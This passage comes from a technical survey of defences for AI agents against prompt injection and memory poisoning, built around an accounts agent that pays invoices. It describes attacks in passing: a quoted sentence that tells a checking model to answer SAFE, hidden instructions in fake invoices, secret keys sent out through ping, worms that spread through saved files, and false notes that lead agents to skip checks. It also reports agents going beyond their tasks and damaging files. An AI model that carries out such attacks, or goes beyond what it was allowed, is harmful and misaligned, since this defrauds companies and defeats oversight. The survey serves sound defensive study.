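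False holds were much more common when sharing was the right thing to do. In tests where the owner would consent if asked, FlowSeal completed only 32.7% of the disclosures, while the other defences completed 61% to 87%. Shim and colleagues attribute this to the agent asking for consent less often. But the agent still asked 0.71 times per run on average, so other obstacles probably contributed.

FlowSeal's tests also excluded prompt injection. This is a serious gap for an accounts agent, because the checking model reads text that an outsider may have influenced. A supplier could ask the agent to quote a sentence in its reply, and that sentence could be an instruction to the checking model to answer SAFE.

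### Does FIDES leave enforcement to the model?

In FIDES, the application checks each proposed call before running it, and the model can't skip the check, according to Costa and colleagues' description and published algorithm. Shim and colleagues write instead that the language model performs all policy enforcement, which would make FIDES vulnerable to their attacks.

In AgentDojo tests, attacks on FIDES succeeded only when the checks were off. The model decides when to open a variable and what to ask the quarantined model, but a bad decision there leads to a more restrictive label, and the checks still run.

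Shim and colleagues didn't test FIDES against the new attacks. With correct labels, it should stop the agent from copying Mark's diagnosis onto Emily's page, as long as it treats her message as untrusted. In another attack, which is harder to stop, Emily lists true and false statements about Mark and asks the agent to delete the false ones, so that whatever remains must be true. Because the agent never writes anything confidential, FIDES would block this only if its policy counted a deletion on a shared page as sending data.

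### SafeFlow and its release conditions

*SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) also uses models to examine what an agent is doing, but it makes the final decision by fixed rules. It is designed for groups of agents that divide up a task. One agent might read a file of passwords, another rewrite it and a third email it out, with no single step looking harmful.

The system labels protected sources, such as passwords, and carries the labels from agent to agent. It holds any action that is hard to undo, such as sending data outside or overwriting files, until three conditions are all met:

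- The user's task requires the action.
- The target, such as the recipient of an email, is authorised for that task.
- The path that led to the action doesn't match a forbidden pattern, such as passwords going to an outside address.

A model can quote passages as evidence for these checks, but its explanation can't remove a label or authorise a release. If a model concludes that a payment is fine because the invoice mentions the finance director's approval, the payment still has to wait for separate evidence of authorisation.

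Models still label the original request, plan the work and summarise what happened at each step. The rules always give the same result for the same records, but if a model fails to notice that a file contains passwords, the records will show no forbidden path for the rules to detect.

Dai and colleagues tested SafeFlow on four benchmarks, most of them built around harmful requests rather than planted text. The results differ from FlowSeal's in what they measure, so they don't show which system is better:

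| | FlowSeal | SafeFlow |
|---|---|---|
| What decides the release | A separate model's one-word answer | Fixed rules, using evidence from models |
| Harm that got through | 0% to 3.3% of sensitive items | 12.7% of attacks on average, down from 69.3% without a defence |
| Harmless tasks completed | 72.4% | 89% to 92% |
| False positive rate | Not reported | 4.6% to 7.2% |
| Typical false hold | Harmless text that names a protected record | An authorised action with no record of the authorisation |

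SafeFlow let through fewer attacks than the three other defences in the test, the best of which allowed 27.5%. But attackers who hid the labels, split the task more finely or disguised the tools succeeded 21% to 25% of the time, and one method of rewording the request raised the rate to 32%. These rates are too high for the only control protecting a bank account.

The ban on release by explanation seems to have helped. When the researchers planted false claims of authorisation in text that SafeFlow's own model would read, the attack success rate rose only from 12.7% to 15.4%. They did not report refining these claims over many attempts, which a determined attacker would do.

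The default rules have seven labels, none of them for payments. A larger version has 14, including one for payments that requires evidence that the task needs the payment and that the account, amount and authorisation are valid. With the larger version, the attack success rate fell to 8.9% and the false positive rate rose from 5.9% to 7.4%. If the 7.4% rate applied to invoices, a company receiving 1,000 genuine ones a month would have about 74 wrongly held.

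### How mail releases a file

Microsoft's Safe Attachments releases a file automatically when detonation finds nothing harmful. The recipient gets the whole file, unchanged, so a clean result in effect serves as approval to use everything in it for any purpose.

Releasing a file after a sandbox test isn't robust, because the file's author can influence the result. Malware that waits before acting, or that recognises the sandbox, passes the test and is released. Mail systems can tolerate this partly because antivirus software continues to monitor the file after someone opens it. There may be no later check on a payment that an agent sends to the wrong account, so an agent's rules should release less at a time and rely on evidence the sender can't control.

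The drawback is more false holds. SafeFlow's false positive rate is several thousand times the 0.001% that Microsoft reports for Defender. The two figures measure different things, but that alone can't explain so wide a gap. A mail filter mostly has to recognise something bad, whereas SafeFlow also requires evidence that an action is authorised, and companies often don't record that evidence where a program can find it.

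If Defender holds a password-protected attachment, the recipient can release it by entering the password, but a payment held for lack of authorisation needs approval from someone with the authority to give it.

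## Release by a person, of the data or of the action

If a payment fails the application's checks, a person can release it either by approving the payment, which lets that one tool call run, or by endorsing the invoice, which makes the application treat the invoice's text as trusted.

Kolluri and colleagues compare endorsing data with approving actions, using the example of a harmless but untrusted email that lists ten tasks, each requiring a consequential action. If the planner reads the email without an endorsement, its context becomes untrusted and the user has to approve each of the ten actions. If the user endorses the email first, the context stays trusted and the planner can complete all ten tasks without asking again.

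### What the person has to judge

To approve an action, the user has to know exactly what the agent is about to do and whether the task calls for it. If an agent reads an invoice and asks to pay $4,180 to the supplier's account on record, a clerk can fairly easily compare the request with the purchase order. The clerk doesn't have to decide whether the rest of the invoice can be trusted.

An endorsement covers the whole document, so the clerk has to judge every line and predict what the agent might do with it. But the clerk may not see every line. The fake $88,000 invoices contained instructions invisible to humans, and a clerk who endorsed such a PDF would have endorsed the hidden text too. The application should therefore show the clerk the text that the model will read, not just the page as it normally appears.

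If the clerk approves one bad action by mistake, the application still asks for approval of the next one, but after a mistaken endorsement of data it may not ask again. Suppose the to-do email has a hidden eleventh item, an instruction to send last month's correspondence to a stranger. If the clerk endorses the email, the context stays trusted, so the trusted-action rule allows the agent to send the correspondence. Any notes the agent makes from the list will also carry a trusted label.

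Kolluri and colleagues let users endorse untrusted data but not declassify confidential data in the same way. They prefer to have a person approve each disclosure, because whether the agent should reveal something private depends heavily on the situation.

### How PRUDENTIA chooses what to ask

PRUDENTIA, their version of FIDES, tries to ask as few questions as possible. It works like this:

1. Each tool's description includes the rule for using it, and the planner can see the label of its own context.
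2. Before the planner opens a variable containing untrusted text, it has to explain why it needs the text and list the tool calls it expects to make afterwards.
3. If the list includes consequential actions, the planner can ask the user to endorse the text. If the user agrees, the text enters the context as trusted.
4. If the planner expects no such actions, it can open the variable without asking, which taints the context. The application then opens all the other variables too, because hiding them no longer helps.
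5. The application checks every call as before and requests approval for any call that fails.

If the planner predicts badly, for example by opening an email without an endorsement and then needing to make a payment, the user gets an extra approval request.

In one test, a user asked for a summary of the day's appointments and a link to reset a password. The plan was only to display text, so the planner opened the appointment descriptions and an email and finished the task without asking a person. The policy allowed this, but the user received a link from an untrusted email and could have clicked it even if an attacker had sent that email.

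### Counting interruptions

Kolluri and colleagues use two measures of how much an agent depends on people. Let *v*ᵢ be the number of human interventions in task *i*, and *n* the number of tasks.

human load = sum of *v*ᵢ over the tasks the agent completes

completion at *k* = number of tasks completed with *v*ᵢ ≤ *k*, divided by *n*

Suppose an agent attempts four tasks. It completes one without help, one with a single approval and one with five, and fails the fourth. Its human load is 6. Its completion rate is 25% with no approvals, 50% with at most one and 75% with no limit.

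These results are from AgentDojo. The basic agent requests approval for every consequential action, while the other two request it only when a call fails a check or, in PRUDENTIA's case, when the planner requests an endorsement.

| Model | Human load, basic agent | Human load, FIDES | Human load, PRUDENTIA | Completed without help, FIDES | Completed without help, PRUDENTIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
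| GPT-4o | 59.4 | 7.8 | 23.8 | 50.3% | 42.5% |
| o3-mini | 48.2 | 18.8 | 16.4 | 50.1% | 59.1% |
| o4-mini | 48.6 | 36.8 | 19.2 | 53.2% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5 | 52.0 | 41.3 | 7.3 | 57.1% | 72.7% |

In the main reported results, PRUDENTIA completed up to 9 percentage points more tasks without help than FIDES (with o3-mini) and needed up to 1.9 times fewer interventions (with o4-mini). The gains were much larger with GPT-5, at 16 points more tasks and 5.7 times fewer interventions. With GPT-4o, PRUDENTIA was worse than FIDES on both measures. The design seems to need a model that plans well, which suggests that newer models would benefit too.

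With GPT-5, PRUDENTIA needed about one intervention for every 11 tasks it completed, while FIDES needed roughly one for every two. PRUDENTIA completed 79.5% of tasks with at most one intervention and 80.0% with no limit. Because of its extra planning, the average task with GPT-4o cost 3.9 to 6.3 cents, about twice as much as with FIDES.

Human load excludes failed tasks, so an agent can get a lower load by failing difficult ones. It also counts an endorsement the same as an approval, although reading a long email to endorse it takes more effort than checking one payment.

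On WASP, the test with imitation GitLab and Reddit sites, the basic agent needed an average of 1 to 3.7 approvals per task, depending on the site and model. Attacks diverted it from its task in 15% to 61% of cases. PRUDENTIA needed no approvals and no attacks succeeded, because it could comment or upvote without reading the posts.

No real people took part in either test. Kolluri and colleagues assume that users approve every harmless call in a successful task and stop every harmful one. The results therefore show how often the agent would ask for help, but not how safe the users' answers would be.

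### A simulated reviewer who gets tired

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) simulates a less idealised reviewer. The simulation uses no real models, and the paper's tests of real models include no human review.

The real models were Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, two small open-weight models. Each faced 156 attacks per defence. The strictest policy check allowed only the actions that the user's task required. With this check in place, the smaller model proposed the attacker's action in 64% of runs and the larger one in 84%, but only two attacks on the smaller model and 12 on the larger one got through.

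All 14 successful attacks were on the same task, writing a report on a pressure reading, and the planted text made the agent report something false. The check couldn't stop this because the agent had permission to write the report. The numbers are low partly because the check used the same list of permitted actions as the scoring. But these cases show where a person might help, because somebody who knows the real pressure could spot a false report.

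The simulations added such a person. Harm was the severity of the worst action that got through, from 0 to 10, averaged over many runs. Writing a false file scored 3, for example, and sending out confidential data scored 10. The simulated reviewer caught a harmful request with probability

*h* = 0.9 × max(0.3, 1 − 0.3*L*) × 0.93ᵏ

where *L* is the average number of harmless requests per task and *k* counts the attacker's earlier attempts and requests. With 0.57 harmless requests per task, the reviewer catches 75% of harmful requests at first but only 36% after ten earlier ones. These numbers are assumptions, not measurements of people.

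Against a model that always obeys the attacker, the strict check alone left an average harm of 0.69. Adding a reviewer for only the most severe actions made no difference, because the check had already blocked them. When the reviewer also saw less severe actions in any session containing untrusted text, harm fell to 0.26.

With human review but no policy check, the attacker got a severe action through in every run, and harm reached 10. Even a reviewer who never tired let one through in 93% of runs, because the attacker could try repeatedly. If a reviewer misses 10% of harmful requests, an attacker who can make 22 independent requests has about a 90% chance of getting at least one approved (1 − 0.9²²).

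Aljumaily and colleagues therefore tried capping requests. Once the agent had made a set number in one task, the application automatically denied any more.

| Cap on requests per task | Harm with strict check and review | Harm with review only | Severe actions with review only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24 | 10.00 | 100% |
| 4 | 0.24 | 7.59 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.22 | 4.40 | 37% |
| 1 | 0.04 | 2.25 | 17% |

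A cap of one reduced the share of harmless tasks completed from 96.9% to 96.4% with the strict check, and from 99.5% to 95.4% without it. But these tasks needed only one to three tool calls. With a cap of two, an agent working through the ten-item list would have to stop at the third item unless the user had endorsed the email. A sensible cap depends on how many requests the task normally needs.

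### How carefully people check

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* says that a security design has to allow for human error, and recent measurements suggest that it should allow for a lot of it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show that users are careless.

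In an experiment reported in the same article, a research company had 1,053 paid professional testers work with the agent, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Aljumaily and colleagues had assumed that a fresh reviewer would catch 90%, so their simulation probably greatly overstates how effective human review is.

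Anthropic was justifying a decision to replace most of these prompts with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in a practice environment, where they had less to lose than on their own projects. Even with these reservations, 13.6% is too low for a person to be the only safeguard.

The automatic check also returns control to the user if it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. This is nearly the opposite of a cap on requests. Returning control helps when the check wrongly blocks legitimate work, but a hijacked agent that keeps trying could have its actions reviewed by someone who is tired.

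A reviewer's decision also depends on what the reviewer can see. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the totals. A planted instruction makes the agent copy the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the filename looks ordinary, so reviewers can recognise the problem only if they know how the agent made the file.

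They asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them harmful. Each volunteer used one of four approval screens:

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the call | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's original limits and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
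| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

A reviewer might learn from the statement in the last row that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. Most of the improvement came from providing the facts. The benefit of arranging them is uncertain, because the statistical range runs from 20 percentage points fewer harmful approvals to four points more. Arranging them also didn't help when the harm depended on a connection across several steps. Volunteers approved seven of 30 such requests with both the log and the summary.

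Half of the requests in this experiment were harmful, so the volunteers had good reason to be suspicious. A clerk who sees one harmful request a year may do worse. The summary also has to be accurate. In separate tests, the monitor behind it detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and gave no clear result for the other six.

Standing rules are meant to reduce questions to the user, but they can work against the user. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading bank transactions or announcing publicly that the user was travelling.

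People who decided on every action approved 40% of these seven actions. Another group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and then approved 67% of the excessive actions the agent asked them about. Overall, the share of excessive actions blocked was about 20 percentage points lower in the group with rules. Setting rules may have made people feel protected, but Yan's study doesn't establish why they blocked less.

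Some of these approvals were probably deliberate. Nearly everyone let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which the user hadn't requested but might well appreciate. The study therefore measures how often people let an agent exceed its task, which is not quite the same as how often they miss an attack.

Many developers approve agents' actions quickly, even though they should understand the risks better than most users. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. It was 70% among developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents, and 43% among the others. This gap remained after controlling for how much people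 used agents. Training people about the danger may therefore not be enough to make them read the approval prompts.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of the reports, users had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts. In 31, the prompt displayed a command without explaining its effect. For example, approving "python3 setup.py" runs whatever code is in that file.

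Frequent approvals may also come from fatigue rather than trust. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) reports that people reviewing code written by agents approved more of it over time while commenting 28% less. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or pressure to finish work. An application shouldn't treat 50 quick approvals as evidence that the user wants to stop being asked.

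People also can't refuse an action if the application never asks them to approve it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code, which required approval for many commands that could send data out but let the network command ping run without it. An instruction in a code file told the agent to read secret keys and send them out through the address lookup that ping triggers.

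Nobody seems to have published comparable measurements for quarantined mail, whether recipients release it or, for Microsoft's most serious verdicts, administrators do.

### Fewer questions about larger decisions

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most of the 15 production systems it examined request approval for individual commands or calls. An accounts clerk would find it easier to review a complete list of proposed payments, with the supplier, account and amount for each, than to approve each command or call separately.

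Anthropic's figures suggest that users read the plans that Claude Code presents for approval more carefully than its requests for individual permissions. Users reject 39% of the plans but only 3% of the requests. They may reject plans mainly because they want the work done differently, so the figures don't show that they would catch an attack.

Approving a list could also be a good compromise for the to-do email. The planner would read the email in an untrusted context and propose ten exact actions, which the user could approve all at once without having to trust the whole email. A hidden eleventh item would either appear on the list as an action or fail the check later because it wasn't on the list.

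### Tying a release to one version and one use

A careful approval is of little use if the agent can change the action afterwards. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes that people approve a digest, a short code computed from the exact instruction. Changing the instruction produces a different digest, which the approval doesn't cover. The approval also doesn't change the agent's general permissions.

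The reason for approving an action can disappear even if the action's details stay the same. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, give the example of an application that approves marking invoice 4711 as paid just before the company blocks the supplier. Their system, EffectMatch, ties the approval to the target, the new value and the current state of the task. The approval also expires and can be used only once. Blocking the supplier changes the state, so the approval is no longer valid.

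EffectMatch marks the approval as used before it carries out the action, so if the program then crashes, it can't use the same approval to pay twice. Zhang and colleagues tested the system on 206 public business tasks. It allowed all the correct operations and blocked all the incorrect changes they tried. The tests started from correct approvals, so they don't cover a clerk who approves the wrong thing.

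For the accounts agent, a release might look like this:

| Part of the release | What the clerk agrees to | What voids it |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The PDF the clerk read, identified by its digest | Any change to the file |
| Permitted use | One payment for this invoice | Any other action, or a second payment |
| Recipient and amount | $4,180 to the supplier's account on record | A different account or amount |
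| Company records | An approved supplier and an open purchase order | The company blocks the supplier or closes the order |
| Expiry | 5 p.m. on Friday | The deadline passes |

Suppose the supplier keeps its invoices in a shared folder and emails a link. The clerk reads the PDF on Tuesday and releases it for payment on Thursday. On Wednesday, somebody replaces the file with another of the same name, which asks for $6,180 and tells the agent to email an account statement to a new address. This is how the application should handle it:

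1. Before paying on Thursday, the application downloads the current PDF and computes its digest.
2. The digest doesn't match the one in the release, so the application voids the release and stops the payment.
3. It labels the new PDF untrusted. Neither the amount nor the instruction inherits anything from Tuesday's decision.
4. It shows the clerk both versions with the differences marked, and the clerk decides whether to make a new release.

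If the application had tied the release to the filename, the new text would have entered the planner's context as trusted. GitHub's approval labels seem to have a similar weakness, since they stay on an issue after its author edits it. The application also has to use the copy of the file it checked. If it compares the digests and then downloads the PDF again, somebody could replace the file before the second download.

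The application shouldn't simply pay the original $4,180 either. The supplier may have found a mistake in the first invoice, and the clerk approved the payment based on a document that the supplier no longer stands by.

This rule will sometimes cause false holds, because even a supplier's spelling correction changes the digest. The marked differences should let the clerk deal with those cases in a few seconds. Letting the application ignore "minor" changes would be riskier, since a new bank account number may differ from the old one by a single digit.

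A digest of the PDF also doesn't cover anything stored elsewhere. If the invoice refers to a web page for payment instructions, a thief can change the page without changing the PDF. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (2026) addresses this problem in software by tying approval to the contents of every repository file a run is configured to read. The accounts application could do the same with linked pages, or refuse to take payment details from them.

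*Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes a signed mandate for rent and other regular payments, which would otherwise need a new approval every month. The mandate names the parties the agent may deal with, the permitted actions, the actions that still need fresh approval, and an expiry date. Each request includes separate records of whether the agent is acting within the mandate and whether a person approved that specific action. The company could let the agent pay the landlord a fixed sum each month for a year, but require a person to approve any change to the landlord's account number.

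## Recall after release, stored memory and held actions

A company may discover hours after releasing a message that it was harmful, for example when an updated filter detects it or the supplier denies sending it. The company then has to remove the message, find everything the agent derived from it, and stop or repair the agent's resulting actions. Microsoft 365 automates the removal with zero-hour auto purge (ZAP).

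### Zero-hour auto purge

Microsoft keeps updating its spam and malware signatures after it delivers a message. ZAP checks delivered mail against the updates and moves any message that a later verdict condemns. Microsoft's *Zero-hour auto purge* gives different rules for each verdict:

| Later verdict | Messages affected | What ZAP does |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | Read and unread | Quarantines the message |
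| High-confidence phishing | Read and unread | Quarantines the message |
| Ordinary phishing | Read and unread | Moves it to Junk Email, quarantines it or does nothing, depending on the organisation's policy |
| Spam | Unread only | The same |

An agent could accidentally stop ZAP from removing messages as spam if its mail connector marks them as read when it opens them.

ZAP searches only the last 48 hours of delivered mail, and only in mailboxes that Microsoft hosts. Allow lists and an organisation's own mail rules can override it, though rarely for malware or high-confidence phishing. ZAP used to miss deleted messages, but Microsoft (2026) announced in May that ZAP would also search the Deleted Items folder, with the rollout due to finish in late July.

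Microsoft doesn't notify users when ZAP moves a message. An agent's application won't detect the move unless it checks, for example by querying the table of post-delivery events that Microsoft offers administrators.

ZAP can't reverse actions someone took because of the message, such as paying the invoice or copying its account number into the supplier records. A later verdict can also be wrong, and Microsoft's false holds in February 2026 took a week to undo.

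### Copies that outlive the email

After ZAP removes a supplier's email, the agent may still have a summary of it in its notes, the attachment's text in a file, and a line in its long-term memory saying the supplier has a new bank account. *MEMOREPAIR* (2026) describes this problem for summaries, cached outputs and learned procedures, which can remain in use after their source is removed.

Searching for the email's wording may miss these copies, because agents reword what they save. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) warns that an agent can paraphrase a planted instruction into its own note, which then looks harmless and has no link to the email.

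*memorywire* (2026) tested seven ways to clean a memory store that an attacker had poisoned. Deleting every entry from an untrusted source worked best, with a recovery score of 0.64. Using content detectors to find the bad entries scored 0.036, close to the score for doing nothing, because a plausible false fact doesn't look like an attack. Every automatic method failed when the attacker's instruction was inside an otherwise genuine entry from a trusted source, because removing the instruction also destroyed the genuine fact, so a person has to review those entries.

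Deleting everything from untrusted sources would remove too much from the accounts agent's memory, because most of its information about suppliers came from their emails. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) found a similar problem in a memory system that ranked trusted entries above untrusted ones. When the preference for trusted entries was strong enough to resist attack, the system retrieved none of the entries it needed and answered only about 4% of 120 questions correctly.

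Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, conclude that no method yet guarantees that a deleted entry has stopped influencing the agent, even if the deletion was precise. They add that the problem is harder once the agent has passed the entry to other agents.

### Distrusting whatever a tainted agent writes

One way to limit the damage is to distrust the agent's notes from the start. Zha and Wang (2026) developed such a defence in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* after building an attack that spreads through agents' saved files. A planted message makes an agent write the attacker's text to a file. When the application loads the file in a later session, the agent passes the text on to other agents. In tests, the attack infected a chain of three agents without human help.

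Zha and Wang's defence, like the tracked loop, treats anything a model writes after reading untrusted text as tainted. Only a procedure outside the model can clear the taint. They call this step declassification, but it is really endorsement, because it restores trust.

The application applies the rule differently to each kind of storage:

- **Core settings.** The agent can't write to the files that define its identity and security rules. Only a trusted update from outside, such as a signed one from an administrator, can change them.
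- **Ordinary files.** The agent can write to these, but the application won't load a tainted file into the model while high-risk tools, such as email, are switched on.
- **Long-term memory.** The agent's notes go into a waiting area that the application never loads automatically. A program moves a note into trusted memory only if it has an approved format and source, a limited scope and level of authority, and an expiry date.

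The application also blocks high-risk actions, or asks for approval, after the model reads any outside text. It lifts this restriction when it resets the context or when an outside procedure clears the text.

Suppose the accounts agent reads an invoice on Monday and saves a note about the supplier's new account. On Friday, the application won't load that note into a session that can make payments. The agent can still read the note in a session without the payment tool. An ordinary program can also check the note, as long as the program returns only a limited result, such as whether the account number is valid.

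Zha and Wang prove that an attack can't complete all its steps if the application checks every relevant read and action, keeps the labels between sessions and starts from trustworthy files. The proof doesn't cover mistakes in clearing content. They count explicit approval as one acceptable way to clear it, so a clerk who wrongly approves the note makes it trusted.

Zha and Wang tested the defence on one agent framework and report that it blocked every attack they had demonstrated without disrupting legitimate work. They give no false hold rate, and they postponed publishing the delay it adds until the affected developers have had time to respond. Some false holds seem certain because the format for trusted memory excludes free-form instructions about the future, so a useful note such as "phone this supplier before changing its bank details" would stay in the waiting area.

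A small test of another defence, A-MemGuard, suggests that a defence can wrongly hold most harmless entries. In *The Misattribution Gap* (2026), A-MemGuard blocked eight of ten harmless entries and detected only seven of 14 harmful ones.

### Records that make recall possible

An untrusted label is not enough for a recall, because it doesn't identify the email a note came from. If 50 invoices arrive in a week, notes about all of them have the same label. To recall one invoice, the accounts application would need these records:

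| Record | What the application stores | How it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The message's identifier, sender and time of arrival | Connects a later verdict to the email the agent read |
| Version | A digest of the exact text the agent read | Shows whether the agent read the harmful version |
| Derived items | Each summary, note and file, with the items that went into it | Finds copies in different words |
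| Releases | Who or what released the content, and for what use | Shows which permissions to withdraw |
| Actions | Each payment or email, its sources and whether it has gone out | Separates what the company can cancel from what it must repair |

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, recommends similar records for agents' memories, including how each entry was transformed and where the agent later used it. The company could then withdraw only the affected entries. One simple test of whether a recall worked is to count how often the agent still uses withdrawn entries.

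Of the three memory formats that *MemShift* (2026) compares, only one has a field for the source document's version. The field is optional, and the format has no rule for withdrawing an entry when the source changes. *When Evidence Changes* (2026) describes a check that rejects a new entry if any of its sources has changed since the agent read it. This prevents some outdated entries, but it doesn't check whether the sources were trustworthy.

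The records also need protection from the agent itself. A false note that "the supplier confirmed this account by phone" could lead an agent to skip a real check. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) studied such attacks, which succeeded 98% to 100% of the time with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini but 44% with the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Its defence keeps a separate log of the safety steps the agent has completed, and only trusted code can write to it. The accounts application could require an entry in such a log before it accepts that the call was made.

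Tamper-evident storage makes later changes visible, but Jha and colleagues point out that it can't show whether the content is harmful. If the agent saves a thief's account number on Monday and nobody alters it, the number will pass an integrity check on Friday. The researchers found that current defences tend to check an entry only when the agent writes it. They suggest combining tamper-evident storage with regular checks of old entries.

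A protected record can also contain a mistake from the start. Wang and colleagues note that if a model wrongly infers that one item supports another, signing the record preserves the mistake. They also found that none of the 25 benchmark entries in their catalogue measures how well an agent recovers, so evidence on recall is still limited.

### Holding the agent's outputs

Recall is much easier if the agent's actions haven't taken effect yet. GitHub Agentic Workflows, the system that filters issues by source, also holds the changes an agent wants to make. GitHub's *Security Architecture* and GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) describe the process:

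1. The agent has read-only access to GitHub. When it tries to post a comment or propose a code change, a tool records the request in a file without carrying it out.
2. After the agent finishes, a separate job has a second agent examine the recorded requests. By default, this agent uses the same AI engine as the first, but its instructions are to look for leaked secrets, malicious code and breaches of policy. This job can't change anything on GitHub and returns only a pass or a fail.
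3. If the verdict is a fail, the workflow stops and GitHub makes none of the changes.
4. If it is a pass, another job with only the necessary write permissions checks the requests against the maintainers' limits, cleans the text and carries them out.

Maintainers choose which kinds of change to allow and how many, such as at most three pull requests per run. A preview mode shows the proposed changes without making them.

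This complements taint tracking because it can stop a harmful change even if nobody knows which text caused it. But an attacker may be able to fool the checking agent too. A false alarm holds all the changes from that run, and GitHub doesn't seem to have published how often false alarms happen. GitHub also acknowledges that an agent may produce plausible but inappropriate content within the limits. In the GitLost attack, for example, the leak was in a public comment that the workflow had permission to post.

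Maintainers can trace a harmful change that gets through, because GitHub normally adds a footer identifying the workflow and run that made it. They can delete a comment, but people may already have read it.

The accounts agent could work the same way. It would have no access to the bank and could only add proposed payments to a queue. A separate program would check each one and send it when due. Until then, the company could recall a payment by removing it from the queue.

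### Separating stored memory by trust

GitHub's agents can save files for later runs in what GitHub calls cache memory. In older versions, an agent that read strangers' issues could save a file that a more trusted agent later used. GitHub's draft specification from October 2026 prevents this by keeping a separate branch of the stored files for each of the four integrity levels.

Agents see only ordinary files, but each run saves its files to a branch determined by the minimum level that maintainers set for what it may read. If a run may read unapproved content, everything it saves goes on the "unapproved" branch, even if it read only approved content. A later run with a minimum of "approved" doesn't receive those files. A run that may read unapproved content also receives files from the "approved" and "merged" branches, and if two files conflict, the run gets the more trusted version.

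Two features should help with recall. GitHub records each run's changes under its run number, so maintainers can see what a bad run saved. Each cache's name includes a short code computed from the filter settings. If maintainers block an attacker's account, the code changes, and the next run shouldn't load files saved under the old settings. This is a quick way to start again, but it also discards useful files.

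The draft has two weaknesses. It puts files that predate the branches on the "merged" branch, which has the highest trust, although nobody knows where they came from. Also, if the application finds no cache with the right name, it falls back on any cache whose name begins with "memory-", which could bring back files saved before the maintainers changed the settings. GitHub plans to remove the fallback in a later major version. Until then, cautious maintainers should delete old caches themselves.

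### Recalling an invoice

Suppose a forged invoice for $4,180 in a real supplier's name arrives at 10 a.m. on Monday. The agent mentions a new bank account in its summary, and a clerk types the account number into the supplier records. The agent saves a note about the change, emails the sender a confirmation and schedules the payment for 9 a.m. on Wednesday.

On Tuesday afternoon, Microsoft classifies the email as high-confidence phishing, and ZAP quarantines it. The payment hasn't gone out, so the company can still stop it:

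1. The application finds the purge in Microsoft's table of events and matches the message to its own records.
2. It immediately suspends the payment and any other unfinished action that depended on the email, and stops loading the agent's note.
3. The clerk cancels the payment if the bank already has the instruction, and waits for the bank to confirm.
4. The clerk calls the supplier on a number from before Monday and restores the old account number. The application may not find this change by itself, because the clerk typed the number by hand.
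5. The application traces the summary, the note and anything the agent derived from them. It quarantines them so that investigators can read them but the agent can't.
6. The agent reruns the affected work without the forged invoice.

*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes a similar repair for agents' memories. The repair keeps a conclusion if separate, trusted evidence supports it, and reruns only the steps that affect the final answer. For example, if a purchase order shows that the company owes the supplier $4,180, the debt should stay in the records even though the invoice was forged.

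Suspending the payment before cancelling it also limits the harm from a mistaken verdict. If the supplier quickly confirms the invoice is genuine, the payment can still go out on time. The confirmation email cannot be recalled, and the thief now knows that somebody processed the invoice.

Suppose instead that the verdict arrives at 9:30 a.m. on Wednesday, half an hour after the payment went out. The application can still clean up the agent's notes, but that won't recover the money. The clerk has to ask the bank to stop or return the payment, and whether that works depends partly on whether the thief has already moved the money.

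The company must also keep the payment in its records. If it restored the agent to its state on Monday morning, the agent might pay the same invoice again. The records should show that $4,180 went to the wrong account and that the company may still owe the real supplier. The clerk should check for other payments meant for the supplier since Monday, because they would have gone to the thief's account too.

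If Microsoft recognised the email as harmful at 11 a.m. on Wednesday, ZAP wouldn't remove it, because more than 48 hours would have passed since delivery. The company could delay the first payment to any changed account until at least two days after the email arrived, so that ZAP's 48-hour window would end before the money was sent. Honest suppliers with new accounts would sometimes wait longer for their money, and the delay wouldn't help if Microsoft never recognised the email as harmful.
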